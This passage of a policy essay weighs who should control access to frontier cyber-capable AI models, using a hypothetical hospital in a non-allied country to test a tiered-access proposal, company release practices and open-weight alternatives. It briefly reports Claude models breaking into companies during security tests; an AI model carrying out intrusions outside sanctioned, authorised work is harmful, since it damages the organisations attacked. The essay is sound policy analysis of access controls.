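Fines suit harms like Grok's images, which a regulator can count and a company can stop producing. They are much less suited to a pandemic, because no fine could repair the damage and the company might not survive to pay it. A government worried about biological weapons therefore has to act before a company releases its model.

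### A hospital in a non-allied country

The dispute over who should control access is easier to judge with an example. Suppose a public hospital in a country that is not an American ally keeps its patient records on old software. Criminals have attacked other hospitals nearby, and its security staff want to use the best available model to find the software's flaws before attackers do.

In June the hospital would have lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. It could have used Fable again from July, if Anthropic sold it in that country, but Fable's filters block a lot of security work. Just before the government stepped in, Anthropic announced an expansion of Project Glasswing that included healthcare organisations, according to Puresource News. The hospital might have hoped to join them, but on 9 July Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations. The executive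 order promises help to hospitals, including access to covered models "where appropriate", but the agency responsible for delivering it protects American infrastructure.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would replace ad hoc decisions with published tiers. Small models for learning would be open to anyone, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use models at the frontier, through recorded access, and nobody could download them. The proposal sorts each model on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of mistakes in its field, and a combined measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. Its tier is the highest that any axis indicates:

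*T* = max{*T_C*, *T_A*, *T_D*, *T_S*}

A model that can break into well-defended systems would be in the top tier even if its developer sold it for teaching.

The hospital has a fair case for access under these rules. Toh and Jain want frontier access to depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, and they don't mention nationality. However, they expect national AI safety institutes to run the scheme in their own jurisdictions, with an international body setting common criteria. The hospital's government may have no such institute, or the United States may not accept its approvals. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the scheme needs regulators to cooperate across borders, and a hospital in a non-allied country can't count on that cooperation.

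Their mathematics has a gap that matters here too. They set the breadth of access, *X*, at the highest level that keeps expected risk below a limit:

*B* = max{*X* : *R* ≤ *R*_max}

Here *B* is the broadest access the rules allow and *R* is the expected risk. The formula leaves out the benefit of access and the harm of refusing it. If a hospital loses its records because it couldn't get the model, that loss doesn't count. The formula also gives only the breadth of access, so a regulator can't use it to decide which organisations to admit. A version that subtracted expected harm from expected benefit for each applicant would be fairer to the hospital but much harder to calculate.

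OpenAI objects to long-term government approval of customers. In June it complained that such a process denies the strongest models to many people who need them, including security teams and partners abroad. The hospital fits that description, and a broad release would give it GPT-5.6 Sol without its having to ask a foreign government. But OpenAI doesn't sell in every country, and it decides for itself who receives its strongest cyber models. A hospital that OpenAI turned away in August had no way to appeal. Removing government approval would speed up access for most customers, but it would not give the hospital a right to access.

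Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Such safeguards could protect the hospital from harm by a model, though they would not help it get access to one. When Claude models broke into companies during security tests this year, the break-ins had nothing to do with a public release, so no rule about customers would have protected those companies. Such a rule also would not stop a government with early access from using a model against a hospital abroad. A law requiring companies and agencies to record and justify their internal use would address that risk, although a foreign hospital would have little chance of enforcing it.

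RUSI comes closest to the hospital's complaint, arguing that gatekeeping shuts out every country other than the United States and that being a trusted partner can bring a company commercial advantages. The June order strongly supports the first point because it did not favour even allies, cutting off British and French users on the same terms as everyone else. There is also some evidence for the second point, as about 20 customers had GPT-5.6 Sol for 13 days before their competitors did. Quartz also reports that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a government stake in the company. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would gain from approving the company's models faster than its rivals'.

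RUSI proposes shared standards so that each company doesn't have to negotiate alone with the US government. That would make decisions more predictable, but if the United States, Britain and the EU set the standards, they could still exclude the hospital as firmly as Lutnick's letter did.

A refused hospital would probably turn to an open-weight model. RUSI expects many countries to do the same, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. This is a reasonable second choice for the hospital, because Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on the British institute's practice networks. Toh and Jain would stop developers from publishing models this capable. That would hinder criminals who use ARTEX, but it would also take away the hospital's only alternative.

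The hospital could benefit from the best model without using it, because most hospitals buy much of their software from outside suppliers. If a supplier with access to Mythos finds a flaw and releases an update, its customers in non-allied countries can install it too. The American order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of flaws and the distribution of fixes. Extending it to foreign hospitals would give them patches but not the ability to attack. These fixes would not cover software that the hospital wrote itself, or a weak password on a system that its suppliers have never seen.
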